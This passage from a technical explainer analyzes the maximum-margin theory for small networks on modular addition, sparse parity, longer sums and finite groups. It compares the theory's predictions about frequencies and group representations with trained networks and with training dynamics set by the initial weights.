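Eight neurons per frequency are more than we need. *Alternating Gradient Flows* proves that six can produce a clean cosine of the sum. Here is one way to do it with optimal neurons. Take two neurons with the same output phase θ. One has both input phases at θ/2, and the other has them at θ/2 + 90° and θ/2 − 90°. Because cos² + sin² = 1, their squares add up to 2 + 2cos(A+B+θ). Multiplying by cos(C+θ) gives

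cos(A+B−C) + 2cos(C+θ) + cos(A+B+C+2θ)

If we use three such pairs, with θ at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the last two terms cancel across the pairs, leaving 3cos(A+B−C). A network of 3(p−1) optimal neurons can therefore reach γ*, so the theorem holds at that width and above. For p = 7, that is 18 neurons instead of 24.

The cancellation depends on each neuron having separate weights for a and b. The network that He and colleagues study uses the same input vector for both, so θᵤ and θᵥ can't differ by 180 degrees as they do in half of these neurons. They prove that even with every frequency present and the phases spread evenly, such a network also raises the outputs for 2a and 2b. On the input (1, 2) with p = 7, the correct output is 3, but the network also raises outputs 2 and 4 by half as much, so the correct output's lead is half of what it would be with separate weights. If we count the shared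 vector twice, once as u and once as v, the network's normalized margin is γ*/2.

Phases matter as much as frequencies here. He et al. also set a network's weights by hand, including every frequency but confining the phases to one fifth of the circle. The loss was 4.82, compared with 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the phases covered the whole circle.

### Why no frequency can be missing

So far we have one maximum-margin network that uses every frequency. The second part of the theorem is that all of them do.

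A maximum-margin network needs every nonzero frequency to produce the right outputs for even a single input pair. In any such network, all the wrong answers have the same output, and the right answer's output is higher by γ*. The list of p outputs is therefore a constant plus γ* times a one-hot vector, which contains every frequency in equal strength. But the outputs are also a sum of multiples of the neurons' output vectors w, each of which has only one frequency, so if no neuron had frequency 3, for example, the outputs couldn't contain it.

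This argument doesn't tell us how much weight each frequency needs, because the multiple (u(a) + v(b))² changes from one input to another. Morwani and colleagues use a different argument that can also answer this question. They treat the output as a function f(a,b,c) of three variables and take the Fourier transform in all three:

f̂(j,k,l) = Σ f(a,b,c) e^(−2πi(ja+kb+lc)/p)

with the sum over all a, b and c. The useful point is (j,k,l) = (ζ, ζ, −ζ), where we can calculate the transform in two ways.

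The transform of f at (ζ, ζ, −ζ), with ζ nonzero, can be computed from the margin. In a maximum-margin network, f(a,b,c) is some function F(a,b), plus γ* whenever c = a+b. Since F(a,b) doesn't depend on c, its transform is zero unless l = 0, and here l = −ζ. The other part is nonzero only at the p² triples with c = a+b. At each of these, the exponent contains ζa + ζb − ζ(a+b), which is a multiple of p, so the triple contributes γ*. The transform at this point is therefore γ*p².

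The total can also be computed by adding up the neurons' contributions. Only the product term 2u(a)v(b)w(c) in a neuron's output matters, because the transform of u(a)²w(c) is zero unless k = 0 and that of v(b)²w(c) is zero unless j = 0. The product term contributes 2û(ζ)v̂(ζ)ŵ(−ζ), which is zero unless the neuron has frequency ζ. Since the total is γ*p² > 0, at least one neuron must have frequency ζ. The same holds for every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2.

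### Equal shares

Morwani and colleagues conclude only that each frequency has at least one neuron, but the two calculations together give a stronger result. In an optimal neuron of length ℓ and frequency ζ, the three Fourier coefficients each have size ℓ√(p/6), and phase alignment makes their angles cancel in the product. The neuron therefore contributes

2ℓ³ (p/6)^(3/2)

whatever its individual phases are. For each frequency, these contributions must add up to γ*p², which doesn't depend on ζ. The cubed lengths of the neurons must therefore have the same sum at every frequency.

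In a network of L2,3 norm 1, the cubed lengths sum to 1. There are (p−1)/2 frequencies, so each one's share of that sum is exactly 2/(p−1), which is one third for p = 7 and about 2.9 percent for p = 71.

The result constrains the neurons' cubed lengths but does not fix the number of neurons at each frequency. A maximum-margin network could have six large neurons at frequency 1 and sixty small ones at frequency 2. He and colleagues require a "fully diversified" network to have the same number of neurons at each frequency, all at the same scale. This is sufficient, but not necessary, for each frequency to have an equal share of the total cubed length.

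### The cost of missing frequencies

We can now work out how much margin a network loses by leaving frequencies out. Let s_ζ be the share of frequency ζ in the sum of cubed lengths, so that the shares add up to 1. Suppose that all the neurons are optimal and that the phases are balanced within each frequency, meaning that everything except cos(A+B−C) cancels. The output for an answer that is off by d is then proportional to

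Σ s_ζ cos(2πζd/p)

which equals 1 at the right answer. The margin depends on the wrong answer with the highest output:

margin = γ* × ((p−1)/p) × (1 − max over d ≠ 0 of Σ s_ζ cos(2πζd/p))

When the shares are equal, the sum is −1/(p−1) at every wrong answer, so the last bracket is p/(p−1). The factor (p−1)/p cancels this bracket, so the formula gives γ*.

Unbalanced phases can't improve on this. If we fix d and average the right answer's lead over the corresponding wrong answer across all input pairs, the terms that depend on the phases vanish, leaving the value the formula gives. The smallest lead can't be larger than this average.

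For p = 7, the cosines at d = 1 are 0.623, −0.223 and −0.901 for frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Other values of d only rearrange these numbers. With one frequency, the highest score for a wrong answer is 0.623, so the margin is 6/7 × 0.377 = 0.32 of γ*. With frequencies 1 and 2 in equal shares, the highest wrong score falls to (0.623 − 0.223)/2 = 0.200, and the margin rises to 0.69 of γ*. The best split is 36 percent for frequency 1 and 64 percent for frequency 2, where the two highest wrong scores are equal at 0.079. Every pair of frequencies gives the same results for p = 7, except that the pair determines which frequency gets the larger share.

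The table also gives the L2,3 norm that each network needs for a margin of 1, with the balanced memorizing network for comparison.

| Network for p = 7 | Margin as a share of γ* | Norm for a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One frequency | 32% | 5.65 |
| Memorizing network | 46% | 5.03 |
| Two frequencies, equal shares | 69% | 4.40 |
| Two frequencies, best shares | 79% | 4.20 |
| Three frequencies, equal shares | 100% | 3.88 |

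The memorizing network has a larger margin than the single-frequency sinusoidal network, even though every neuron in the sinusoidal network is optimal. Sinusoids give a large margin only if the network combines enough frequencies.

The effect is much stronger for larger moduli, because the closest wrong answer then scores almost as high as the right one. For p = 71, one frequency gives 70/71 × (1 − cos(2π/71)), or 0.39 percent of γ*. A network with one frequency needs an L2,3 norm 6.4 times as large as the best network's to reach the same margin. The memorizing network reaches about 17 percent of γ*, and three well-chosen frequencies are enough to exceed that. Frequencies 1, 8 and 22 in equal shares give 28 percent.

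The last few frequencies add very little to the margin. For p = 71, a network with equal shares of 34 of the 35 frequencies still reaches 97 percent of γ*. No network that lacks a frequency can exceed (p−1)/p of the maximum margin. To prove this, let η be the missing frequency, and give each wrong answer the weight 1 − cos(2πηd/p), where d is its distance from the right answer. If we average each answer's output over all input pairs, the weighted average for the wrong answers is zero, so at least one of them has an average output of zero or more. The right answer's average output is at most γ*(p−1)/p, so its average lead over that wrong answer, and therefore the margin, can't be larger than that.

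For p = 71, this limit is 98.6 percent of the maximum margin γ*. A network with a larger margin must contain every frequency, but one at 97 percent need not. The theorem's prediction that every frequency appears can therefore fail when the margin is only slightly below the maximum. The prediction of single-frequency neurons is more robust, because a network at 97 percent must still consist mostly of nearly single-frequency neurons.

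He et al. measured how much the loss rises when frequencies are missing. They set the weights of 128 neurons by hand, giving every neuron the same scale and varying only the number of frequencies. The comparison is fair because adding a frequency doesn't add weight to the network. The average loss fell from 1.64 with one frequency to 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and 3 × 10⁻⁸ with eight. With all the frequencies it was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵.

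### Margin and accuracy

All of these networks can get every answer right, because each cosine is highest at the right answer, and so is any combination of them with positive shares. For p = 71, six neurons of a single frequency, with the phases given above, are therefore enough to solve the full table, while the memorizing construction needs 10,082 neurons. The six-neuron network's margin is tiny, however.

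Trained networks can also be accurate with few frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* examines networks that rely on a small set of frequencies after training on part of the addition table for p = 31. In every training run, a sum of cosines fitted to the training pairs classified every held-out pair correctly. Such networks don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the largest margin. But if margin maximization explains the sinusoids, a trained network with few frequencies must either have stopped short of the maximum margin or fall outside the theorem's conditions.

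A network can reach a reasonable fraction of the maximum margin with few frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) considers a sum of equal-sized cosines with randomly drawn frequencies and bounds the chance that some wrong answer scores close to the right one. For p = 71, the paper's formula gives at least an even chance that 11 random frequencies keep every wrong answer below half the score of the right one. With balanced phases and optimal neurons, that corresponds to a margin of at least 49 percent of γ*.

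The number of frequencies needed for a given fraction grows only in proportion to log p, while the number available grows in proportion to p. McCracken and colleagues describe the margin as growing with the number of frequencies, but in their model each added frequency also makes the network's weights larger. When the norm is fixed, the gain from adding frequencies levels off, because the margin can't exceed γ*.

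## The same argument for parities, longer sums and finite groups

The certificate method works on any task symmetric enough for us to guess the weights on the examples, as long as we can find the best single neurons and combine them so that their errors cancel. Morwani and colleagues apply it to parities and finite groups as well as modular addition, and Li and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) apply it to sums of more than two numbers.

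### Sparse parity

In the sparse parity task, the input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. Nothing in the input marks which k bits matter. When (n, k) = (10, 4), for example, the answer is +1 if an even number of the four relevant bits are −1.

Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the bits, raises it to the kth power and multiplies the result by two output weights, w₊ for the answer +1 and w₋ for the answer −1:

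f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ·x)^k wᵢ

This network is homogeneous of degree k+1, so the matching norm is L2,k+1, which adds up the (k+1)th powers of the neurons' lengths. Each input has only one wrong answer because there are only two possible answers, so the class-weighted margin equals the ordinary margin.

To get a neuron's score, we multiply (u·x)^k by the right answer and by w₊ − w₋, then average over all 2ⁿ inputs. Expanding the kth power gives products of k bits, possibly with repeats. Multiplied by the right answer, such a product averages to zero unless every bit now appears an even number of times. Each relevant bit already appears once in the right answer, so it must appear an odd number of times in the product. The product has only k places, so it must contain each relevant bit exactly once and nothing else. There are k! orders in which this can happen, which gives

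score = k! × (product of the k relevant weights) × (w₊ − w₋)

Weights on irrelevant bits don't appear in this formula, but they do add to the neuron's length, so an optimal neuron has none. For a given length of w, the difference w₊ − w₋ is largest when w₋ = −w₊, and it then equals √2 times that length. The rest is a product of k+1 numbers whose squares sum to 1, which is largest when they all have the same size, 1/√(k+1). The highest score, and the maximum margin in Theorem 8 of Morwani and colleagues, is

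γ* = √2 × k! / (k+1)^((k+1)/2)

The theorem holds for networks with at least 2^(k−1) neurons. In every maximum-margin network, each neuron with nonzero weights has input weights of equal size on the k relevant bits and zero on the others. Its two output weights are equal and opposite, and the sign of the product of the input weights on the relevant bits determines which of them is positive. As a vector, the output weights have length equal to the size of each of those input weights.

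For k = 4, γ* = 33.9/55.9 = 0.607. An optimal neuron of length 1 has input weights of ±0.447, but on its own it gives the wrong answer for 8 of the 16 patterns of the relevant bits. If all four weights are positive, its margin is 6.48 for the 2 patterns in which the bits all agree, −0.40 for the 8 in which one bit differs from the other three, and 0 for the remaining 6, where the weighted sum is zero. The average of these margins is 0.607.

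Eight neurons fix this, one for each choice of signs on the last three relevant bits. Suppose all the relevant bits are +1, and leave out the common scale factor. The neuron with four plus signs contributes 4⁴ = 256 to the right answer. Four neurons have an odd number of minus signs, and each contributes −2⁴ = −16. The other three contribute nothing. The total is 192, and the same calculation gives 192 for the right answer on every other input.

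Morwani and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons on the (10,4) task for 30,000 steps of gradient descent, with a small penalty on the L2,5 norm. The neurons with the largest weights had the predicted form, and the normalized margin approached 0.607.

The maximum margin γ* doesn't depend on the number of irrelevant bits. With four relevant bits, it is the same whether the input has 10 bits or 1,000, although finding the relevant bits is much harder with 1,000.

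### Sums of more than two numbers

Li and colleagues study adding k numbers mod p. Each neuron has k input vectors and one output vector, and it raises the sum of its k selected weights to the kth power. As before, the degree is k+1, so the norm is L2,k+1.

As with two inputs, any term in the expanded power that leaves out an input averages to zero. The only terms left contain each input exactly once, and there are k! of them. In terms of frequencies,

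score = k!/((p−1)p^k) × Σ û₁(j) û₂(j) … û_k(j) ŵ(−j)

with the sum over all j except 0. A frequency must now be present in all k+1 vectors to contribute anything. With the best phases and amplitudes, a frequency with power z contributes in proportion to z^((k+1)/2). The exponent was 3/2 for two inputs and is 5/2 for four, so the cost of mixing frequencies rises with k. A neuron split equally between two frequencies has 71 percent of the top score for k = 2, 50 percent for k = 3 and 35 percent for k = 4.

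Each maximum-margin network again uses every frequency, and each of its neurons has a single frequency and an output phase equal to the sum of its k input phases. The maximum margin γ* decreases as 1/p^((k+1)/2) for large p, while the memorizing network, generalized to k inputs and balanced, has a normalized margin proportional to 1/p^k. For p = 47, the sinusoidal network's margin is about 5 times the memorizing network's when k = 2 and about 116 times when k = 4. If margins lead training to sinusoids, training should favor them much more strongly for longer sums.

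Li and colleagues prove their theorem for networks with at least 2^(2k−2)(p−1) neurons. The number comes from their construction. Expanding cos(A₁ + … + A_k − C) gives 2^k products of sines and cosines. Each product takes 2^(k−1) neurons, by the same cancellation of signs that worked for parities. That makes 2^(2k−1) neurons for each of the (p−1)/2 frequencies:

| Numbers added | Neurons in the construction | For p = 47 |
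|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4(p−1) | 184 |
| 3 | 16(p−1) | 736 |
| 4 | 64(p−1) | 2,944 |
| 5 | 256(p−1) | 11,776 |

Each extra number multiplies the width by 4 and the size of the table of sums by p. The memorizing network for k = 4 and p = 47 would need 39 million neurons.

The theorem proves that a number of neurons exponential in k is enough for a maximum-margin network, but not that it is necessary. For k = 2 we have already seen a construction with 3(p−1) neurons instead of 4(p−1), and nobody has shown that the growth with k is unavoidable. Li and colleagues nevertheless read the theorem as showing that a maximum-margin network needs exponentially many neurons in k. They relate this to Daniely and Malach's result that, for parities, a network with one hidden layer needs either exponentially many neurons or exponentially many training steps.

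To test the theorem, Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 neurons on half of the 4.9 million sums for k = 4 and p = 47. Almost all the power in each neuron ended up at one frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over the 23 frequencies. They found the same for k = 3 and k = 5. The theorem assumes the full table, but these results suggest that its conclusions still hold when half the table is missing, at least for a table this large.

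Li and colleagues also report that grokking in two-layer transformers becomes weaker as k grows from 2 to 5, and suggest that this is because the task becomes more complicated. But they also lowered p from 97 to 5 to keep the data sets at a similar size, so the experiment can't separate the effects of k and p. They acknowledge that their theorem does not fully explain the result.

### Representations and characters

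A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element must leave the others unchanged, and every element must have an inverse. The numbers 0 to p−1 form a group under addition mod p. Another example is S3, the six ways of rearranging three objects. One is the identity, which leaves everything in place. Three are swaps of two objects, and two are cycles of all three. Order matters in S3, since a swap followed by a cycle differs from that cycle followed by the swap.

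A representation assigns a matrix R(g) to each element g so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: R(a)R(b) = R(ab). It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. S3 has three irreducible representations:

- The trivial representation assigns the number 1 to every element.
- The sign representation assigns 1 to the identity and the cycles and −1 to the swaps.
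- The standard representation treats the three objects as the corners of an equilateral triangle. The cycles become rotations by 120 and 240 degrees and the swaps become reflections, all written as 2 × 2 matrices.

The character χ of a representation is the sum of the diagonal entries of each matrix. Elements of the same kind, which form a conjugacy class, have the same character:

| Representation | Dimension | Identity | Swaps (3) | Cycles (2) |
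|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Standard | 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

A character is always largest at the identity, so χ(abc⁻¹) is largest when c = ab. This generalizes the cosine identity for modular addition. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) point out in *A Toy Model of Universality* that a rotation by 2πζ(a+b−c)/p has the character 2cos(2πζ(a+b−c)/p), so the cosines that networks compute for modular addition are characters too.

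Representations also replace waves in describing the weights. If we fix one position in a representation's matrices and list the entry there for every group element, we get a vector with one entry per element. For S3, the trivial and sign representations give one such vector each and the standard representation gives four. These six vectors are orthogonal, so any weight vector of length 6 is a unique linear combination of them. A neuron uses a single representation if all three of its weight vectors are combinations of that representation's vectors.

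### The theorem for groups

The task is now to output ab, given two elements a and b of a finite group G. The network is the squared network used for modular addition, with weight vectors of length |G|, the number of elements in G. Theorem 9 of Morwani and colleagues applies to groups whose irreducible representations can all be written with real numbers. The integers mod p under addition are not such a group when p is an odd prime, so modular addition needs its own theorem.

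Let d be the dimension of a representation, and let all sums run over the irreducible representations except the trivial one. The theorem has two conditions:

- The network has at least 2 Σ d³ neurons.
- For every conjugacy class C other than the identity, Σ d^1.5 χ(C) is negative.

The maximum margin under the L2,3 norm is then

γ* = 2 / (3 √(3|G|) × Σ d^2.5)

In every network that reaches the maximum margin, each neuron uses a single representation, and every representation except the trivial one appears in at least one neuron.

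For S3, the width is 2 × (1³ + 2³) = 18. The second condition takes two lines to check:

- For swaps, 1 × (−1) + 2.83 × 0 = −1.
- For cycles, 1 × 1 + 2.83 × (−1) = −1.83.

Both are negative, so the theorem applies. The sum of d^2.5 is 1 + 5.66 = 6.66, so γ* = 2/(12.73 × 6.66) = 0.0236.

The character condition is needed because the wrong answers can no longer all have the same weight in the class-weighted margin. With equal weights, the best neuron that uses a d-dimensional representation has a score proportional to 1/√d, so sign neurons score highest. But a network of sign neurons can't distinguish the identity from a 3-cycle. For S3, equal weights give an upper bound of 0.0314 on the margin, which no network reaches.

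Morwani and colleagues instead choose the weights so that the best neurons of all the representations tie. In S3, a wrong answer c differs from the right one by a swap or a cycle, depending on abc⁻¹. The neurons tie when each of the three answers off by a swap has a weight of 0.150 and each of the two off by a cycle has a weight of 0.275. The character condition guarantees that these weights are positive. A negative weight would break the argument, because the class-weighted margin would no longer be an upper bound on the ordinary margin.

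The network that completes the certificate uses 2d³ neurons for each representation to compute χ(abc⁻¹), and multiplies each character by the representation's dimension d. For S3, the right answer scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. An answer that is off by a swap scores 1 × (−1) + 2 × 0 = −1, and one that is off by a cycle scores 1 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1. All the wrong answers therefore have the same score, as in modular addition.

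For modular addition, every frequency must have an equal share of the neurons' total cubed length. The same calculation for groups gives each representation a share proportional to d^2.5, where d is its dimension. In S3, the sign representation gets 15 percent and the standard one gets 85 percent. The standard representation alone distinguishes all six elements, so a network can get the answers right without sign neurons, but it then reaches at most 78 percent of γ*.

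Morwani and colleagues trained squared networks on S3, S4 and S5, the groups of rearrangements of three, four and five objects, with a penalty on the L2,3 norm:

| Group | Elements | Width the theorem requires | Width trained | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 18 | 30 | 50,000 |
| S4 | 24 | 126 | 200 | 50,000 |
| S5 | 120 | 1,190 | 2,000 | 75,000 |

In all three cases, the normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. Each neuron started with a random mixture of representations and ended with only one. The gradient shrinks exponentially as the network's answers become more confident, which slows progress toward the maximum, so Morwani and colleagues repeatedly doubled the learning rate, from 0.05 to 1,638 for the two smaller groups.

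Higher-dimensional representations ended up with more neurons, as in the construction. This doesn't show that the margin is responsible, because He and colleagues found the same trend on S4 and attribute it to the random starting weights, which contain more of the higher-dimensional representations. They also trained on a group of 21 elements whose representations are not all real, and each neuron again settled on one representation together with its complex conjugate.

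### When the margin favours some representations

The character condition holds for S3, S4 and S5, though only just for S5, where the sum for the 24 cycles of all five objects is −0.30. It fails for S6. It also fails for a smaller group, A5, which consists of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps. A5 has four irreducible representations besides the trivial one:

| Representation | Double swaps (15) | Three-cycles (20) | Five-cycles (12 + 12) |
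|---|---|---|---|
| First 3-dimensional | −1 | 0 | 1.62 and −0.62 |
| Second 3-dimensional | −1 | 0 | −0.62 and 1.62 |
| 4-dimensional | 0 | 1 | −1 and −1 |
| 5-dimensional | 1 | −1 | 0 and 0 |

For the double swaps, the sum in the condition is 5.20 × (−1) + 5.20 × (−1) + 8 × 0 + 11.18 × 1 = 0.79. Making all four representations tie would require negative weights on the wrong answers that are off by a double swap.

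In this case, Morwani and colleagues choose a subset of the representations and an equally large subset of the conjugacy classes. They solve one set of linear equations for weights on the wrong answers that make the chosen representations tie, and another for shares for the neurons that make the chosen wrong answers tie. If the solutions are nonnegative, and no representation or class outside the subsets does better, they have a certificate. Each neuron in a maximum-margin network then still uses a single representation, which must be one of those chosen.

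In A5, this works if we leave out the 5-dimensional representation and the double swaps. The two 3-dimensional representations each get 36 percent of the total cubed length, and the 4-dimensional one gets 28 percent. Under the corresponding weights, the best 5-dimensional neuron scores only 93 percent as much as the others, so a maximum-margin network can't contain one. The right answer's lead over answers that are off by a double swap is a third larger than its lead over the other wrong answers, so the double-swap answers are no longer tied for second place. Adding 5-dimensional neurons until all the wrong answers tie would lower the margin by about 3 percent.

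The selection is stricter in S6. The cycles of five objects give a positive sum, 1 − 27 − 27 + 64 = 11. Solving the same equations shows that the maximum-margin networks use only 5- and 10-dimensional representations. They leave out the sign representation, both 9-dimensional ones and the 16-dimensional one.

For addition modulo a prime p, the margin can't favour one frequency over another. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero factor mod p leaves the addition table unchanged, and a suitable factor turns any frequency into any other. In A5, however, no relabelling of the elements can turn a 5-dimensional representation into a 3-dimensional one. Groups like A5 therefore allow a sharper test of the margin explanation than modular addition does, because the theorem predicts which features a network should use, and in what proportions.

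### Which representations trained networks use

The best-known experiments on groups do not match these predictions. Chughtai and colleagues trained ReLU networks and one-layer transformers on seven groups, including S5, S6 and A5. Their main network had 128 hidden neurons and learned S5 from part of its multiplication table. After training, 119 neurons used the standard representation, 7 used the sign representation and 2 were always off. The characters of these two representations explained 84.8 percent of the variance in the outputs. Removing the standard representation's product matrices from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, so the network depended on them.

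The neurons in this network specialize as the theorem predicts, but the network lacks most of the representations. Over 50 runs with different random starting weights, the networks most often learned just two representations, usually the same two. The table compares these results with the maximum-margin network for S5. The last two columns follow from Theorem 9 and its proof. The final column gives the largest possible margin for a squared network that uses only that representation.

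| Representation of S5 | How often the networks learned it | Share in a maximum-margin network | Largest margin on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (1-dimensional) | Most often | 0.4% | 0 |
| Standard (4-dimensional) | Most often | 12% | 55% of γ* |
| Standard times sign (4-dimensional) | Less often | 12% | 83% of γ* |
| Two 5-dimensional | Less often | 21% each | 79% of γ* each |
| 6-dimensional | Never | 33% | 75% of γ* |

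The representation that should have the largest share never appeared in any of the 50 runs.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the networks didn't meet its conditions. They used ReLU, were trained on only part of the table, and were penalized with ordinary weight decay, which limits the Euclidean norm. They were also narrow. The main network had less than a third of the 432 neurons that the proof's construction uses for the 6-dimensional representation alone. Morwani and colleagues changed all of these conditions at once when they trained 2,000 neurons with squared activations on S5, so we can't tell which accounts for the difference.

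The networks learned the standard representation more often than its product with the sign representation. This is harder to explain by width, because the two have the same dimension and need the same number of neurons in the construction. Chughtai and colleagues note that the product performs better for the same weight norm. This is consistent with the table, where the product reaches 83 percent of γ*, while the standard and sign representations together reach at most 78 percent. If the margin decided between the two, we would expect the networks to learn the product more often, unless the ReLU or the different norm reverses their order.

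The order in which networks learn representations may matter here. In these runs, the sign representation consistently appeared early, although it contributes little to the final margin. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows squared networks learning representations one at a time, in an order that depends on how the inputs encode the group.

Researchers also disagree about what these networks compute. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network turns a and b into representation matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them to form R(ab), and compares the result with each candidate c. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiments on S5 and S6 with the same architecture and concluded instead that the neurons sort permutations into cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the group. Combining the whole subgroup with one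 element gives a coset, and the cosets divide the group into non-overlapping sets of equal size. For example, the permutations in S5 that leave object 1 in place form a subgroup, and its cosets sort all 120 permutations by where they send object 1.

In one example, the contribution of a to a neuron is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on its coset. The contribution of b takes the same five values, arranged so that the two sum to zero exactly when ab sends object 1 to position 5. The neuron then outputs zero. ReLU also makes the output zero when the sum is negative, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to cover those inputs. The 25 combinations of an object and a position together identify every permutation in S5.

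The two accounts describe different algorithms but imply the same representation for a neuron like this one. A weight vector lies entirely in the standard representation if it depends only on where a permutation sends object 1 and its values sum to zero. The neuron therefore uses a single representation, consistent with Theorem 9. But the theorem doesn't explain why the weights are constant on cosets. Within a representation, the best neurons can point in any direction, much as the phases were free in modular addition, and only some of those directions give such weights.

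With other subgroups, a neuron can fit the coset description but be ruled out of a maximum-margin network because its weights mix representations. Stander and colleagues found that almost every neuron took a small number of values that matched the cosets of some subgroup, but some subgroups of S5 have cosets that don't correspond to a single representation. If we sort the permutations by where they send a pair of objects, for instance, weights that are constant on the cosets can mix the standard representation with a 5-dimensional one.

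## The case for the training path: initial weights set each neuron's frequency

Margin maximization does not determine which frequency each neuron learns. He et al. trace each neuron's frequency to the first part of training, before the loss has fallen noticeably, when the random initial weights give one frequency in each neuron a head start. Analyzing only the finished network would miss this process.

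### How a frequency grows

He and colleagues analyze squared neurons that use the same input vector for a and b. Any starting vector is a sum of cosines, so each frequency in a neuron has an amplitude α and phase φ in the input vector, and an amplitude β and phase ψ in the output vector. The frequency's misalignment is D = 2φ − ψ. The two input phases are equal, so phase alignment means D = 0.

While the outputs are close to zero, reducing the loss amounts to raising the average class-weighted margin. Each frequency in each neuron adds its own term to this average, proportional to α²β cos D. Gradient training moves the weights up the slope of the sum, which gives

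dα/dt = 2p αβ cos D

dβ/dt = p α² cos D

dD/dt = −p (4β + α²/β) sin D

The body of the paper has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the appendix derivation and a direct calculation from α²β cos D both give a plus sign.

No equation contains the amplitude or phase of another frequency or another neuron, so each frequency in each neuron evolves independently. The cosine of the misalignment D controls growth, so a frequency grows when D is within 90 degrees of zero and shrinks otherwise. The sine of D controls rotation, which moves D towards zero from either side. A frequency that shrinks at first therefore begins to grow once D is within 90 degrees of zero.

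Dividing the second equation by β gives the percentage growth rate, p(α²/β) cos D. Doubling both amplitudes doubles this rate, so the ratio between a larger frequency's amplitude and a smaller one's grows over time, whereas under ordinary exponential growth it would stay constant. Larger amplitudes also speed up the rotation, which raises cos D and speeds up growth further.

### A race between two frequencies

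Suppose a neuron contains two frequencies, A and B. A starts with both amplitudes at κ and perfect alignment, while B starts 60 degrees out of alignment. The table shows solutions to the equations for two versions of B, one starting at the same size as A and one starting 20 percent larger. Output amplitudes are in multiples of κ, and time is in units of 1/(pκ).

| Time | A, aligned | B, 60° off, same start | B, 60° off, larger start |
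|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.55 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 40 |

When A and B start at the same size, A wins, reaching 21.5 by time 0.6 while B reaches only 6.7. By then B's misalignment is less than a tenth of a degree, so its phase no longer slows it down. But the misalignment delayed B's early growth, and because growth accelerates, that short delay becomes a large gap.

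If B starts 20 percent larger, it wins despite its phase. An advantage of about 8 percent is enough to make up for 60 degrees of misalignment, and about 45 percent is enough for 120 degrees, where B shrinks before it grows. Starting sizes usually differ by more than 45 percent. If the weights are independent normal random numbers, the standard deviation of a frequency's amplitude is about half its mean.

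At this stage the frequencies don't slow each other's growth, although He and colleagues describe them as competing. The winner is the one that reaches a useful size first. The theory therefore requires small starting weights, which leave time for a gap to open between the frequencies. By the time A has grown a thousandfold, B, starting at the same size, has grown less than tenfold.

A neuron keeps more of a second frequency when the two strongest competitors start out closely matched. With p = 23, a neuron has eleven frequencies, and if all of them start at the same size, the two smallest misalignments are 15 and 30 degrees on average. With those misalignments, when the leading frequency has grown a thousandfold, the second still has about 5 percent of the leading frequency's amplitude. The neuron is then nearly pure, but the remainder doesn't disappear under the equations for small weights.

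The same feedback operates between neurons. He and colleagues report that training with the square activation, which makes the equations solvable, is often unstable because the few neurons with the best-aligned starting phases grow so fast that they dominate the output before the others have grown enough. They suggest normalizing the gradient, and use ReLU for most of their experiments.

### What the theorems cover

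He et al. prove three results about this first stage, all for the square activation and the full table. As before, κ is the starting amplitude.

| Result | Starting weights | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 5.2 | One random frequency in each neuron, at amplitude κ | The other frequencies stay negligible while the weights remain within a constant factor of their starting size |
| Theorem 5.3 | The same | The phases align while the weights are still small, and in the limit of infinitely many neurons they end up evenly spread |
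| Corollary 6.1 | Every frequency in each neuron, all at amplitude κ, with random phases | The frequency with the smallest misalignment outgrows the others by any chosen factor, with a probability that approaches 1 as p grows |

Theorem 5.2 shows that training preserves a single frequency, which is weaker than showing that it produces one. Theorem 5.3 depends on α²β sin D staying constant as a frequency grows, so the misalignment has to fall. In the example above, B's misalignment drops from 60 degrees to 1 degree while its output amplitude only triples.

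Corollary 6.1 covers neurons that start with a mixture of frequencies. Its proof compares the winner with the runner-up and bounds the time the winner needs by a multiple of log(p)/(pκ). But the corollary assumes that all frequencies start at the same size, which ordinary random weights do not satisfy. It therefore doesn't cover the claim that a frequency can win by starting larger, though the equations and simulations support that claim. Both Theorem 5.3 and the corollary also describe the simplified equations, which become exact only as the starting weights shrink to zero.

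For ReLU, He and colleagues calculate a single gradient step for a neuron that already has one frequency. The step reinforces that frequency but also adds some weight at its multiples, in amounts that fall off roughly as 1/r² for the r-th multiple. For example, a ReLU neuron of frequency 1 gains a small component at frequency 3. This fits the observation in *Where Do Features Come From?* that neurons with squared activations learn purer sinusoids.

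Random initialization could also explain why wide networks contain every frequency, without any neuron having to respond to what the others have learned. No frequency has an advantage on the addition table, so each neuron's winning frequency is equally likely to be any of the (p−1)/2 possibilities. For p = 71, a network of 500 neurons would almost certainly include all 35 frequencies, with about 14 neurons at each, give or take 4. A network of 50 neurons would miss about 8 of them.

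Margin maximization requires a stricter condition, that every frequency has an equal share of the total cubed length. Random assignment makes the shares only roughly equal, unless later training adjusts the neurons' sizes.

### Frequencies that arrive one at a time

In He and colleagues' equations, the neurons don't interact. *Alternating Gradient Flows* covers later training, when some neurons have grown large enough to change what the rest can usefully learn. The theory divides neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones, which affect the output. It then alternates between two steps.

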